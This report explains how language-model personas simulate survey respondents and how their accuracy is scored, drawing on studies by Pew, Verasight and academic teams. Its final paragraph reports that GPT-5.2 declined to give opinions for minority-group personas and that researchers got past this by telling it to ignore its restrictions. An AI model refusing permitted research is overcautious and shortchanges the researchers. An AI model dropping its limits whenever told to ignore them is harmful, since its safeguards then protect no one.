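# Simulating people's views on AI with language-model personas: accuracy, labelling and misuse

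## What is a simulated respondent, and how is its accuracy scored?

A simulated respondent is a language model that answers survey or interview questions in place of a person. Someone gives the model a description of a person, called a persona (a retired teacher in Ohio who votes Republican, say), and tells it to answer the questions as that person would. The answers arrive in seconds and cost very little, and companies and pollsters have begun to use them where they once had to find and interview people. Some writers prefer "synthetic respondent", and many call a set of these respondents a "silicon sample".

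How accurate a simulation appears depends a good deal on what its answers are compared with. It can match the national percentages on a question exactly and still be wrong about individual people. A score that sounds high may be no higher than the score from giving a fixed answer to every question.

### What the model does with a persona

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given the text so far, called the context, it computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It picks one of the likelier tokens partly at random, adds it to the text, and repeats. Changing the context changes the probabilities. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced silicon sampling, gives the example that after "Can you come", the word "home" is likely and "bananas" is not, while replacing "come" with "eat" reverses this.

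A persona works the same way. The model's training text came from many writers, and in that text people's opinions correlate with who they are. Once the context describes a strong Republican, the words that strong Republicans tend to write become more probable. One persona in *Out of One, Many* was a first-person description of a young, upper-class, conservative white man that stopped just before he listed four words for typical supporters of the Democratic Party. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, completed the list with "liberal", "socialist", "communist" and "atheist".

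GPT-3 could only continue a text, so the persona had to look like the start of one. Today's models follow instructions, so a researcher can state the role directly. Gligorić's slide presentation on AI in survey production, *Valid Survey Response Simulations*, shows a prompt that places the model in a dietary survey, supplies a demographic profile and asks for everything eaten and drunk in the past 24 hours. The output is a plausible day's food: sweet tea with lemon, a grilled chicken breast, an apple, some brown rice. This list is the model's estimate of what a person with that profile might report, and the same prompt could well produce a different list the next time. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, describe such answers as "predictions, not measurements". They wrote for Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has a stake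 in the matter, but the description is accurate.

### A population, a surveyed person, a public figure

People use personas to stand for three quite different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

A **simulated sample** is a set of personas that represents a population. A researcher might write 1,000 personas whose ages, incomes and party loyalties match the population's proportions, ask each one the same question, and count the answers. The share giving each answer is meant to match the population's, but no persona has to correspond to a real person. Argyle and colleagues state that their approach "does not imply that the model can simulate a specific individual".

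A **digital twin** stands for a specific individual who has already answered a long questionnaire or sat for an interview, and its persona contains that person's own answers. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave the model each participant's responses to more than 500 questions, about 128,000 characters of text per person. A twin is meant to answer a new question as the person would, and a researcher can check this by asking the person.

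A **named-person persona** stands for an identifiable public figure, such as a minister, a chief executive or a well-known AI researcher. It is built from what that person has published or said in public, some of which may already be in the model's training data. Unlike someone answering a questionnaire, the person chose the subjects and the audience, and may never have said anything about the question at hand. A wrong answer from an anonymous persona, such as an Ohio teacher, misinforms readers about a group, but a wrong answer under a famous name can be mistaken for a real quotation.

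Current usage blurs these distinctions, especially the one between samples and twins. The "digital twins" in the title of Morris and colleagues' report are personas that take their demographics from census records and their politics from a statistical model. None represents a particular person who was interviewed, so they form a simulated sample. The summary of the Pew Research Center's test, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith and colleagues, 2026), also refers to digital twins, although the test is about how well they estimate "the public mood". eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) describes a "Digital Twin Evaluation Framework" from the Collective Intelligence Project, a group that runs surveys and discussions on public attitudes toward AI. The framework scores predictions about demographic groups and involves no individual twins.

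The terms matter because evidence that a simulation is accurate for one use doesn't show that it is accurate for another. A firm whose simulated sample comes within two points of a national poll hasn't shown that it can predict a particular customer. A set of twins can rank customers well from least to most interested and still get the average level of interest wrong.

Survey fraud is a separate problem, in which people use AI to fill in real online surveys and pass the answers off as human. The Pew Research Center regards this as a threat to "opt-in" surveys, which people sign up for themselves. Such fraud deceives the researcher, whereas a researcher who uses a simulated sample knows that AI is producing the answers, even if the reader may not.

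### Where the idea came from

Argyle and her colleagues at Brigham Young University circulated their paper in September 2022 and published it in a journal the following year. They argued that a language model contains many biases, each tied to a kind of person, and that a suitable description can select among them. Most discussion at the time treated bias as a single fault to be reduced. Selecting a bias this way requires a property they named *algorithmic fidelity*, the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model mirror those in real human groups.

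Silicon sampling was their remedy for a particular difficulty, namely that the people who write the internet are not a cross-section of the people who vote. Let V be a vote and B a backstory, meaning a description of the voter. The model's overall prediction is then

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B), summed over all backstories.

If no backstories are supplied, the model provides both factors, and its P(B) reflects the people who wrote its training text. Argyle and colleagues instead took backstories from real participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, and used the model only for P(V | B).

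This adjustment corrects the mix of people but not the model's estimates of how each group votes, so it can make the overall prediction worse. Suppose that a population is half young and half old, that young people wrote 80% of the training text, and that the model estimates agreement with some statement at 60% among the young and 30% among the old. Unadjusted, it predicts 54% agreement overall. With the right mix of ages, it predicts 45%. If the model is right about the young but the true figure among the old is 50%, real agreement is 55%. The adjustment has made the prediction worse by removing one of two errors that nearly cancelled out. Argyle and colleagues make the general point that researchers must first establish a model's fidelity for the topic and the groups they care about.

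The paper proposed four criteria for establishing it. Generated answers should be indistinguishable from human ones; a reader should be able to infer the persona from the answer; the answer should follow naturally from the persona; and the relationships between background, ideas and behaviour should match those in human data. GPT-3 did well on the first criterion. Human judges thought that people had written 61.7% of the real four-word lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. But this tests plausibility, and a list can sound human even if people who fit the persona would seldom write it. The paper set no numerical thresholds, on the grounds that the right statistics vary with the data and the discipline. Later researchers chose their own, which is one reason published accuracy figures are so hard to compare.

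### Who uses simulated respondents, and why

Market researchers have taken up the method fastest. Simile, a year-old company in Palo Alto, raised $200 million in July 2026 at a valuation of $2 billion (Dina, 2026, *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*). The pharmacy chain CVS had used 400,000 of Simile's simulated consumers to work out how to get patients to take their medicine. Simile puts its accuracy at 85–99%, but that range is impossible to interpret without knowing how accuracy was measured. The polling company YouGov (2026) sells a product in which AI twins answer immediately and live panellists check the answers within half an hour. Gallup has begun its own research, according to Morris and colleagues.

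Simulated respondents are also spreading to politics. For *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Karpas (2026) interviewed researchers about simulated focus groups for election campaigns. eWEEK described public institutions turning to AI to anticipate reactions to climate laws or zoning reforms, though it named no agency that does so. But the Pew Research Center does not use AI to create or model public opinion, according to Deane (2026) in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*.

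Simulated respondents are attractive because polling people is slow and expensive. Morris and colleagues estimate that roughly 0.5 to 2 percent of Americans will complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts, so getting 1,000 interviews means trying to reach about 50,000 to 200,000 people. Gligorić puts the price of a four-week survey at $20,000. A researcher who then notices a badly worded question has to pay again, whereas rerunning the survey with simulated respondents costs almost nothing.

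### Scoring a simulated sample

The usual measure of a simulated sample's accuracy is the mean absolute error, which is the average gap, in percentage points, between the simulated and real shares across the answer options. The following invented results are for a survey that asks whether AI will do more harm than good.

| | Real people | Simulation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 50% | 62% | 12 points |
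| Disagree | 30% | 36% | 6 points |
| Unsure | 20% | 2% | 18 points |

The distances add up to 36, and dividing by three options gives a mean absolute error of 12 points.

A single error figure cannot show where the error lies. Here the simulation gives almost no "unsure" answers and divides the people who were unsure between the two camps. An analyst who leaves out "unsure" and recalculates the percentages among people with an opinion gets 62.5 to 37.5 for the real survey and 63.3 to 36.7 for the simulation, an error of less than one point. The error figures with and without "unsure" are both correct for the same data, and a vendor could publish either.

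The error also depends on the number of answer options. Shares sum to 100, so the distances can total at most 200 points, and the largest possible average distance falls as options are added. If the questionnaire had offered two more answers that nobody, real or simulated, chose, the error in the example would have fallen from 12 points to 7.2 without any improvement in the simulation. Errors on a yes-or-no question and a seven-option question are therefore not directly comparable.

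Most published scores concern the topline, the result for the whole population before it is split by group. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in the topline, so a simulation that puts agreement 10 points too high among Democrats and 10 points too low among an equal number of Republicans gets a perfect topline. Comparing only average answers hides even more, because on a five-point scale, a population split evenly between 1 and 5 has the same average as one where everyone answers 3. The Collective Intelligence Project's framework avoids this by scoring the predicted spread of answers within each group.

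It would be unfair to expect zero error from a simulation, because even a second real poll would not exactly reproduce the first. Morris and colleagues therefore compute a *sampling floor*, the average error that chance alone would produce in a real poll of a given size. They draw 1,000 of their real respondents at random, measure how far the shares in that sample differ from those in the full data, and average the result over 100 draws. For the invented 50/30/20 split, the floor is about 1.1 points with 1,000 respondents and about 3.6 points with 100. An error of 12 points is thus about ten times what chance would produce in a normal-sized poll of 1,000. Adding simulated respondents will not reduce it, because the error comes from the model's probabilities rather than the number of draws from them.

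The floor somewhat understates the error of real polls. It covers only random sampling error, while real polls also have errors because most people refuse to take part and because of how questions are worded. Elections are a harder test because the votes are counted. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared simulated polls and polling averages with the results of 14 races, using the root mean squared error, which squares each miss before averaging so that large misses count more. The error was 8.3 points for the simulated polls and 6.4 for the polling averages.

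Few survey questions are ever settled by a count of ballots. In *Frontiers in Making up People*, Recht (2026) describes the number of ballots for a candidate as a hard quantity, which a forecaster may predict by any method, with or without talking to people. The share of voters who favour that candidate today is much fuzzier. The share of people who agree that "AI will do more harm than good" is fuzzy in the same way, and an estimate of it can only be checked against another survey, with all the imperfections of surveys.

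### Scoring a digital twin

Researchers can compare each twin's answers with those of the person it simulates. The common measure is *individual accuracy*, which Peng and colleagues define as 1 minus the ratio of the mean absolute deviation to the range of the scale, where the deviation is the distance between the person's answer and the twin's. On a scale from 1 to 7 the range is 6, so a twin that gives 6 for a person who answered 5 is off by one sixth of the range and scores 0.833.

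Suppose five people answer 2, 3, 3, 4 and 3 on a five-point scale, and the model predicts 3 for all of them. Two predictions are off by one point, so the mean deviation is 0.4. Dividing that by the range of 4 and subtracting the result from 1 gives an individual accuracy of 0.9. The model gets this score without distinguishing between the five people, because most people answer near the middle of most scales.

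Random guessing scores well on this measure. Answers picked at random from 1 to 5 would average 0.68 against these five people. The equivalent figure across the questions in Peng and colleagues' study was 0.629, so a simulation there had to score above 0.629 to do better than guessing.

For a single question, *correlation across people* measures whether the people who gave higher answers than others also have twins that gave higher answers than other twins. Individual accuracy does not measure this. The correlation runs from −1 to 1 and does not depend on the overall level of the answers. The *ratio of standard deviations* is the spread of the twins' answers divided by the spread of the people's. A value below 1 means that the twins' answers vary too little, which is called under-dispersion. The next table scores three invented models against the same five people and also gives the mean absolute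 error each would have as a simulated sample.

| Model | Answers | Individual accuracy | Correlation across people | Ratio of standard deviations | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the middle | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0.90 | undefined | 0 | 16 points |
| One point too high | 3, 4, 4, 5, 4 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 24 points |
| Right shares, wrong people | 4, 3, 3, 2, 3 | 0.80 | −1 | 1 | 0 points |

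The model that gives everyone the same answer has the best individual accuracy, even though it uses no information about individuals. Its correlation is undefined because the formula divides by the spread of its answers, which is zero; Peng and colleagues count such cases as 0. The model that is always one point too high has the worst accuracy, but it ranks all five people correctly, and an analyst who knew about the shift could subtract it. The last model would be a flawless simulated sample, but it is useless as a set of twins because it swaps the answers of the person who answered 2 and the person who answered 4.

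It matters whether a correlation is calculated across people or across questions. Correlating one person's answers with their twin's across questions usually gives a much higher figure. Nearly everyone agrees more strongly that hospitals should be clean than that taxes should double, so even a twin with no personal information would follow the pattern of most people's answers. Peng and colleagues point out that an earlier, more encouraging study of twins, which used interviews, reported its correlation across questions.

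Some measures are even easier to score well on. When YouGov announced its validation study, it reported that its twins' answers on a five-point scale were within one point of the real person's 90% of the time and matched exactly 58% of the time. In the example above, the model that always gives 3 is within one point for all five people and exactly right for three. The 90% figure is more informative when compared with the result for twins given only basic profile data, which came within one point 78% of the time.

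### Allowing for people's own inconsistency

People do not always give the same answer twice. Researchers can measure this *test-retest consistency* by asking the same people the same questions some weeks later. It sets a reasonable ceiling for a twin's accuracy, since researchers can hardly expect a twin to predict a person's answers better than that person's own earlier answers do. Many studies therefore divide the twin's accuracy by the human test-retest figure. The 85% that made the interview-based twins well known is such a ratio, as Peng and colleagues note, and does not mean that the twins got 85% of the answers right.

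The correction is fair, but it raises every score, including undeserved ones. If one of the five people changes their answer by one point when asked again, the group's test-retest accuracy is 0.95. The model that always answers 3 then reaches about 95% of human consistency, and blind guessing reaches 72%.

The meaning of a reliability score also depends on what the researchers retested. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a method, developed with the consumer-goods company Colgate-Palmolive, that reached about 90% of human test-retest reliability across 57 surveys. The 90% refers to the ranking of product concepts by how much people wanted to buy them. That ranking may be all the company needs, but it is not evidence that any individual simulated shopper resembles a real one.

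A model can also give consistent answers without matching people's answers. One that always answers 3, for example, is perfectly repeatable whatever people say. *Consistently Wrong* (2026), a post on the research blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, summarises an experiment in which Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr ran one survey on plant-based meat alternatives in three weekly waves, with human participants and with samples from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The simulated samples could become very good at reproducing their own earlier results without becoming equally good at reproducing the human ones.

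## How is a persona built from public sources and made to answer?

To simulate a survey, a researcher collects information about people, turns it into descriptions, gives each description to a language model along with the question, and adds up the answers. Each step loses something about real people or lets the model invent something. The inventions are harder to notice than the losses because they read as smoothly as the facts.

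### What public sources contain

Researchers usually start with census records because these cover almost everyone. The records give age, sex, race and income, but no opinions. Published census tables also tend to show one trait at a time, and a researcher who draws each trait separately can produce implausible personas. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who earns $500,000 a year and cannot afford health insurance. Sampling from data that show which traits occur together avoids this problem.

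Published surveys contain opinions, such as the answers from 5,119 adults in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Pew collected them all in one week of February 2026, so anyone who wants these adults' views on a bill introduced that autumn has to extrapolate. Even this careful sample includes only people willing to take part. The response rate was 3%, counting those who declined to join the panel or later left it.

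Posts, articles and reviews are far more plentiful, but they come from people who like to write in public and who choose their own subjects. Two hundred film reviews may reveal a person's taste and perhaps their age, but probably nothing about how they would regulate AI. The model fills that gap with whatever its training text makes likely for that kind of person.

Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, tested how well personas built from such traces reproduce survey results. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write personas from people's film reviews, shopping histories and answers to unrelated surveys, and guess each person's demographics. For each demographic group in a target survey, they averaged the answers of the 30 personas that matched it most confidently. They compared this method with a persona containing a single fact, such as sex. They measured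 error by *total variation distance*, half the sum of the gaps between simulated and real shares (18 points for the invented survey in the previous section, where the gaps added up to 36).

On the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, the error was 15.1 points with the single fact, 16.3 with shopping histories and 16.9 with film reviews. The error was also 16.9 when the model had no information about the group. Across five target surveys, personas built from unrelated data rarely gave a lower error than the single fact.

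Part of the error came from wrong guesses about demographics, which put personas in the wrong groups. When Lee and colleagues sorted the personas by people's true demographics, the errors fell, in one case from 18.4 to 15.9 points. Only answers from the target survey itself reliably improved accuracy. Personas built from 80% of its questions had lower errors on the remaining 20% than personas built from the single fact in all three random splits, for example 11.1 points compared with 13.1. This method requires an existing survey, so it helps someone who wants to add a question to one.

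### Turning records into a description

The simplest method replaces each code in a data file with a fixed sentence. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) did this with 20 variables from the European Social Survey, so that code 2 for gender became "I am female". This method adds no invented details, but the descriptions left out the party a person supported and were all in English, whatever language the person spoke. The researchers also had to remove seven variables that overlapped with the questions they wanted to ask, because a persona that already contains the answer can't show whether the model would predict it.

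A list of this kind gives only bare facts, so many researchers ask a model to expand it into a description of a person. In one prompt from *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026), the model receives a sex, age, education and income and must write a portrait of 120 to 150 words that includes a name, race, personality, hobbies and most memorable experience. The four supplied facts are real, but the model makes up the rest, including traits such as race that may well affect the persona's answers.

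Li and colleagues tested how simulated opinion changes when a model fills in a persona's details. Their simplest personas contained only age, sex, race and state, drawn from census data. In the second version, a model added income, education and occupation, choosing from Census Bureau categories. The third version added personality, lifestyle and political views, and in the fourth the model wrote a free-form description from the census facts. They created 1,000 personas per state for each version, about a million in total across six open models, and had models vote and answer questions as these people.

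When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and voted as them in a simulated 2024 presidential election, the bare census personas came closest to the real result. The more of a persona the model had written, the further the vote moved toward the Democrats. With the free descriptions, the Democrats won every state, whereas Donald Trump actually won 31. The same drift appeared for 2016 and 2020, even though those results were presumably in the training data, and it persisted when one model wrote the personas and another voted. The direction depends on the model, since Yi-34B, which was tested separately, leaned to the right.

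The drift went beyond elections. Personas with more model-written content more often chose an expensive environmentally friendly car over a cheap conventional one, the humanities over science and engineering, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*. Li and colleagues had no human answers to these questions, so they could show that the invented details change the personas' opinions, but not how far those opinions are from real people's. They did have human answers from Pew surveys for 500 other questions, where the effect of persona type varied by topic.

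A possible cause is that the personas became more cheerful as the model wrote more, full of words like "love", "proud" and "community", with little sign of hardship. *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories* (Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. Given a white man over 65 with a postgraduate degree and a household income under $20,000, a chat model produced a retired university teacher who hikes, photographs landscapes and is "grateful for my blessings". A simulated sample in which most poor people resemble him will misrepresent poverty, even though such a man may exist.

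### Life stories instead of lists

Moon and colleagues proposed a different way of using a model as the writer, called Anthology. They gave a *base model*, trained only to predict text and not to be a helpful assistant, an open-ended request to talk about itself, without specifying any demographics. The model, OpenAI's davinci-002, wrote about 10,000 first-person life stories. These are much less tidy. One narrator, a 30-year-old from Clarksville, Tennessee, was homeschooled, has never had a job and has no friends. By a measure of textual similarity, the stories were about as varied as essays by real people.

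This freedom leaves the narrators' demographics unknown, so Moon and colleagues used a demographic questionnaire to estimate them. GPT-4o searched each story for explicit statements of age, income and education. Where it found none, another model answered the question 40 times as the narrator, which gave a probability for each trait. To match a story to a real survey respondent, a program multiplies the probabilities that the narrator has each of the respondent's traits. For a woman aged 30 to 49, a story with a 0.9 probability of a female narrator and a 0.5 probability of that age group scores 0.45. The highest-scoring story is used for that respondent, with her actual demographics added at the end.

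One of the tests used six questions from a November 2021 Pew survey, which asked how excited or concerned people would be if AI could do household chores, diagnose medical problems and so on. *Anamnesis* (Yu, Suh and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with a successor system that has 34,907 longer stories, written in response to interview questions. Both teams compared the stories with demographic lists, written either as a short biography or as questions with answers. The table shows the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far the simulated answers would have to move along the scale to match the real ones. Two random halves of the real sample differ by 0.081.

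| Model | Biography | Questions with answers | Life stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B (2024 test) | 0.296 | 0.327 | 0.288 |
| Mixtral-8x22B (2024 test) | 0.237 | 0.395 | 0.320 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2026 test) | 0.277 | 0.180 | 0.139 |

The life stories helped a little with one model and a lot with another, but with Mixtral they did worse than a plain biography. The format of the list mattered about as much as the choice between list and story. Moon and colleagues report improvements of up to 18% in matching real answers. In their results, that figure compares well-matched stories with randomly assigned ones on a survey about food and medicine. On the same survey, well-matched stories beat the better list by about 5%.

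The method also seems to need base models. On the food survey, the base version of Llama-3-70B had an error of 0.227 with life stories, while the version trained as an assistant had an error of 0.413. Moon and colleagues suspect that assistant training pulls a model toward a single personality. They tested models from 2024, so the result may not hold for newer ones.

A life story also covers events only up to the time it was written. Yu and colleagues warn that their personas do not react to new events unless someone updates the stories, which limits their use for tracking fast-changing opinion. Gallup is now measuring how quickly simulated answers go out of date.

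### Giving the persona to the model

Most researchers put the description directly into the prompt, but the wording varies. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) identifies nine common types of prompt, which may address the model as the person, describe someone in the third person or imitate an interview. Some prompts state that the person is a Hispanic woman, while others only imply it with a name like Ms. Garcia. Earlier studies found that such choices can change the results.

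When the material is too long for a prompt, a program can use *retrieval*, which divides the material into passages, finds those most similar to the question, and gives the model only these. Synthetic Users, a commercial service, offers retrieval for its customers' own data, according to Yu and colleagues. Retrieval also suits a persona of a public figure who has published a lot. However, the search returns the closest passages even if none is close. If the question is about licences for AI developers, the search may return a paragraph on data privacy, and the model will extrapolate from that.

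A third route is to train the model further on real survey answers. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) adds two small sets of trained weights to a model, one to estimate how often each answer occurs and the other to estimate which answers occur together in the same person. This made the links between simulated answers more realistic without reducing accuracy on single questions, though resampling real respondents still did better. This training requires human answers, which may not exist for a new question about AI.

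The prompt below shows the simplest method. It follows the format that Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) used for the World Values Survey in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, but the woman and the question are invented.

> You are taking part in an opinion survey in the United States. Answer as the person described below would.
>
> You are a 58-year-old woman living in a small town in Ohio. You have some college education but no degree. You work full time as an office clerk, and your household earns about $55,000 a year. You are a white Protestant and usually vote Republican.
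>
> How much should the federal government regulate companies that develop artificial intelligence?
>
> (1) Much more than it does now
> (2) Somewhat more than it does now
> (3) About as much as it does now
> (4) Less than it does now
> (5) Not sure
>
> Reply with only the number of one option.

This description contains nothing about AI, such as whether the woman uses a chatbot at work, fears for her job or has ever thought about the subject. The model has to infer her view from her age, job, religion and party. The word "now" is also ambiguous, because the prompt gives no date and no account of current law. Unless someone adds them, "now" means the latest period covered by the model's training data.

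### Reading off the answer and adding up

Suppose the model's probabilities for the five options are those in the second column below. A program can draw one answer at random according to these probabilities, and over many similar personas the share of answers for each option will approach its probability. But researchers often make the model's choices more predictable by lowering a setting called the *temperature*. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Taday Morocho and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3.

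| Option | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.3 | Always the likeliest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much more | 35% | 38% | 0% |
| Somewhat more | 40% | 59% | 100% |
| About as much | 15% | 2% | 0% |
| Less | 8% | under 1% | 0% |
| Not sure | 2% | under 1% | 0% |

Every column uses the same persona and model, but opposition to more regulation nearly disappears in the third column and is absent from the fourth. A reader who sees only the final percentages cannot tell that a technical setting produced the consensus.

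A program can avoid the problem by reading the probability the model gives each option number as the first token of its reply. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) notes two difficulties: an unconstrained model might begin with "My answer is", and many commercial services reveal only the few most likely tokens. Researchers can instead restrict the model's output to the valid options.

Researchers can also ask the model to state what share of people would choose each answer. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025), a model asked about trust in vaccines might reply with 0.7, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05 for the four options. The researchers average three such replies and compare this method with drawing five single answers, which can only give shares in steps of 20 percentage points.

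The evidence does not favour one method for every purpose. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026), a review, cites a study by Meister and colleagues in which stated percentages could come closer to human answers than repeated sampling did, and a comparison of eight methods by Ahnert and colleagues in which restricted output did best overall on political questions. Percentages for separate questions may give good overall figures, but they do not show which answers belong to the same person. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025) reports that models asked directly for a number on a rating scale cluster around typical answers, and describes collecting a written reply and then converting it to a rating.

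The last step is to add up the answers so that each group counts in proportion to its size, as pollsters do with real respondents. For example, Pew Research Center (2026) selected every non-Hispanic Asian adult on its panel to have enough of them to analyse, then used weights to account for the unequal chances of selection. The arithmetic is the same for a simulated sample, but the weights are applied to the model's estimates instead of people's answers, so they cannot correct a wrong estimate.

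### Does the persona improve the answers?

A persona should at least do better than a prompt without one. Taday Morocho and colleagues tested this on 31 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs whose latest completed wave ran from 2017 to 2021. They described about 2,600 American respondents by up to eight traits each, including age, education, income and religion. Two open models, Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B, answered every question with and without the persona, covering more than 70,000 pairs of person and question in all.

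| | Exact matches without persona | Exact matches with persona |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 37.0% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 39.1% | 39.8% |

Random guessing would match 27.3% of answers. Neither difference between the columns is statistically significant, and a score that gives credit for near misses shows no gain. Without a persona, the model receives the same prompt for everyone and so gives nearly the same answer for everyone, yet adding eight facts about each person did not improve agreement overall. Agreement did shift in some small groups. With Llama, it rose from 32.9% to 36.2% among the 45 least educated respondents and fell from 36.3% to 34.0% among 95 people in the "other Christian" category, though results for groups this small are noisy. Both models are small by current standards and the researchers ran each prompt once, so the test is weak evidence about the best models of 2026.

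A persona might improve a simulated survey's totals more than its predictions of individual answers. *Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026) measured both, using Pew's panel and an international survey. Once the typical model had seen eight of a person's real answers, adding that person's demographic profile cut its error on individual answers by only 3% in one survey and 1% in the other, and improved the totals by less than a point. Without those answers, the profile brought the simulated totals 8 to 10 points closer to the real ones, but so did a randomly chosen stranger's profile. Much of the benefit to the totals therefore seems to come from having varied descriptions in the prompts, whether or not they describe the right people. More detail did not help, and invented personas with nine traits gave worse totals than no profile at all.

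Comparisons between groups need the right profile, but the model uses it mainly as a label. In the Pew data, people with incomes of $100,000 or more are 45 points more likely than those earning $30,000 to $50,000 to own stocks or similar investments outside a retirement account. Wang and colleagues gave models eight of each person's real answers together with a stranger's profile. In the typical model, the gap between the two income groups was 51 points when answers were grouped by the income in the profile, but 2 points when they were grouped by the person's actual income.

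Newer models may use the facts better. With GPT-6.1 Terra, a recent OpenAI model, a stranger's profile improved the totals only a third as much as the person's own profile did.

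## How close do simulated samples come to real polls?

In September 2026 the Pew Research Center published a test of whether AI can reproduce the results of high-quality polls. Smith and five colleagues gave AI models profiles of the people they were meant to simulate, asked them survey questions, and compared the answers with real survey results. They concluded that the simulated surveys estimated public opinion poorly. The errors were especially large for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

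Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that simulated respondents tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal. The results also changed with the AI model, so two firms could describe the same public differently just because they used different models.

Smith and colleagues looked separately at topical questions and at how simulated respondents express certainty and factual knowledge. Errors are likely here because a model may have no information about an event after its training, and far more information than most people have about an older one.

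Pew has some stake in the outcome, since it interviews people, and Smith says it believes that speaking to the public is essential to measuring public opinion. But unlike Verasight, the source of much of the other evidence, Pew is a nonprofit and doesn't compete with simulation companies for customers.

### The first comparisons

In an early study, Argyle and colleagues had GPT-3 predict how participants in the American National Election Studies voted, and its predictions matched their actual choices about 90% of the time, according to Verasight. But a vote is one of the easier things to predict about a person when the prompt already describes their politics.

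In 2024, Bisbee and colleagues gave ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo personas based on participants in the same surveys and asked how the personas felt about various social and political groups. They then checked whether the simulated data led to the same conclusions as the real data, for example about how feelings differ between kinds of people. According to *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026), an article in the trade magazine *Campaigns & Elections*, 48% of the estimated relationships differed significantly from the real ones, and nearly a third of those pointed in the opposite direction. A researcher using the simulated data would therefore have got the direction wrong for roughly 15% of all the relationships.

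ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo is long obsolete, so these percentages are mainly of historical interest. Bisbee and colleagues also found that the same prompt gave different results over three months, and this kind of instability persists. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) gave models the same facts about each respondent, in the same words, and changed only the order of the facts. This alone could move topline estimates by ten points or more.

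### Verasight's series

Verasight published six reports on simulated samples between 2025 and November 2026. It sells surveys of human panels, so it has a commercial interest in simulation performing badly. However, it has released prompts and question wordings that let outsiders judge the tests, and its later reports include a serious attempt to make the method work.

The first report used a poll of 1,500 American adults. Morris and colleagues recall describing each respondent in a short paragraph and having GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, predict the person's answers to three questions. Its estimate of President Trump's approval rating was off by about four points, not much worse than one would expect from a second real poll. Other models did worse. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) quotes errors of 4 to 23 points across models for Trump's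 approval and the "generic ballot", which asks which party's candidate people would vote for in Congress.

The four-point error hid much larger ones. GPT-4o-mini classified about 20% of the people who disapproved of Trump as approving of him. If 55% of the public disapproves, that misclassifies 11% of the public, and the overall result can be within four points only if many other people are misclassified in the opposite direction. On a less familiar question, whether to limit local zoning rules so that more homes could be built, the model showed the wrong side ahead. It also gave almost no "don't know" answers.

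To improve accuracy, Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* used a newer model, GPT-5, and gave it more information about each person, including their voting record and opinion of Trump's tariffs. Estimates became more accurate for the generic ballot but less accurate for Trump's approval rating, and answers on immigration remained badly off. A third report, on brands and products, found larger errors than the political tests had.

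### Questions from working pollsters

For the fourth report, Verasight invited pollsters and market researchers to send in their own questions, which makes the test more realistic than one using only well-known political questions. In *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, Morris and Leff (2026) put the questions to 2,000 American adults and to 2,000 personas played by GPT-5.2. Each persona matched a real respondent in traits such as age, education, income, party and 2024 vote.

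The mean absolute error was 14.5 points across 52 questions that allowed one answer. It was 12.1 points for politics and 23.4 for health care. The total variation distance, introduced in the previous section, is the share of simulated respondents who would have to change their answer for the percentages to match the real ones. It equals the mean absolute error times the number of options, divided by two. With 305 options across the 52 questions, that gives an average of about 43%. For a real poll of 1,000 people, it would be about 2% on a typical three-option question.

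In the simulated samples, popular answers tended to come out too low and unpopular ones too high. When two answers were 50 points apart in the real survey, the simulated gap was about 41 points on average.

The simulated respondents did so badly on questions that allowed several answers that Morris and Leff left those questions out of the averages. One asked which animals, from a rat to a velociraptor, people thought they could beat in an unarmed fight. GPT-5.2 often picked only one or two options, and sometimes combined an option with "none of the above". The simulated respondents never chose 24 of the 77 options in such questions, including one that 40% of the real respondents chose.

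GPT-5.2 tended to avoid giving opinions for members of minority groups, so the researchers told it to ignore any restrictions on generating such data. This instruction may have affected its answers, though it is hard to know whether it did.

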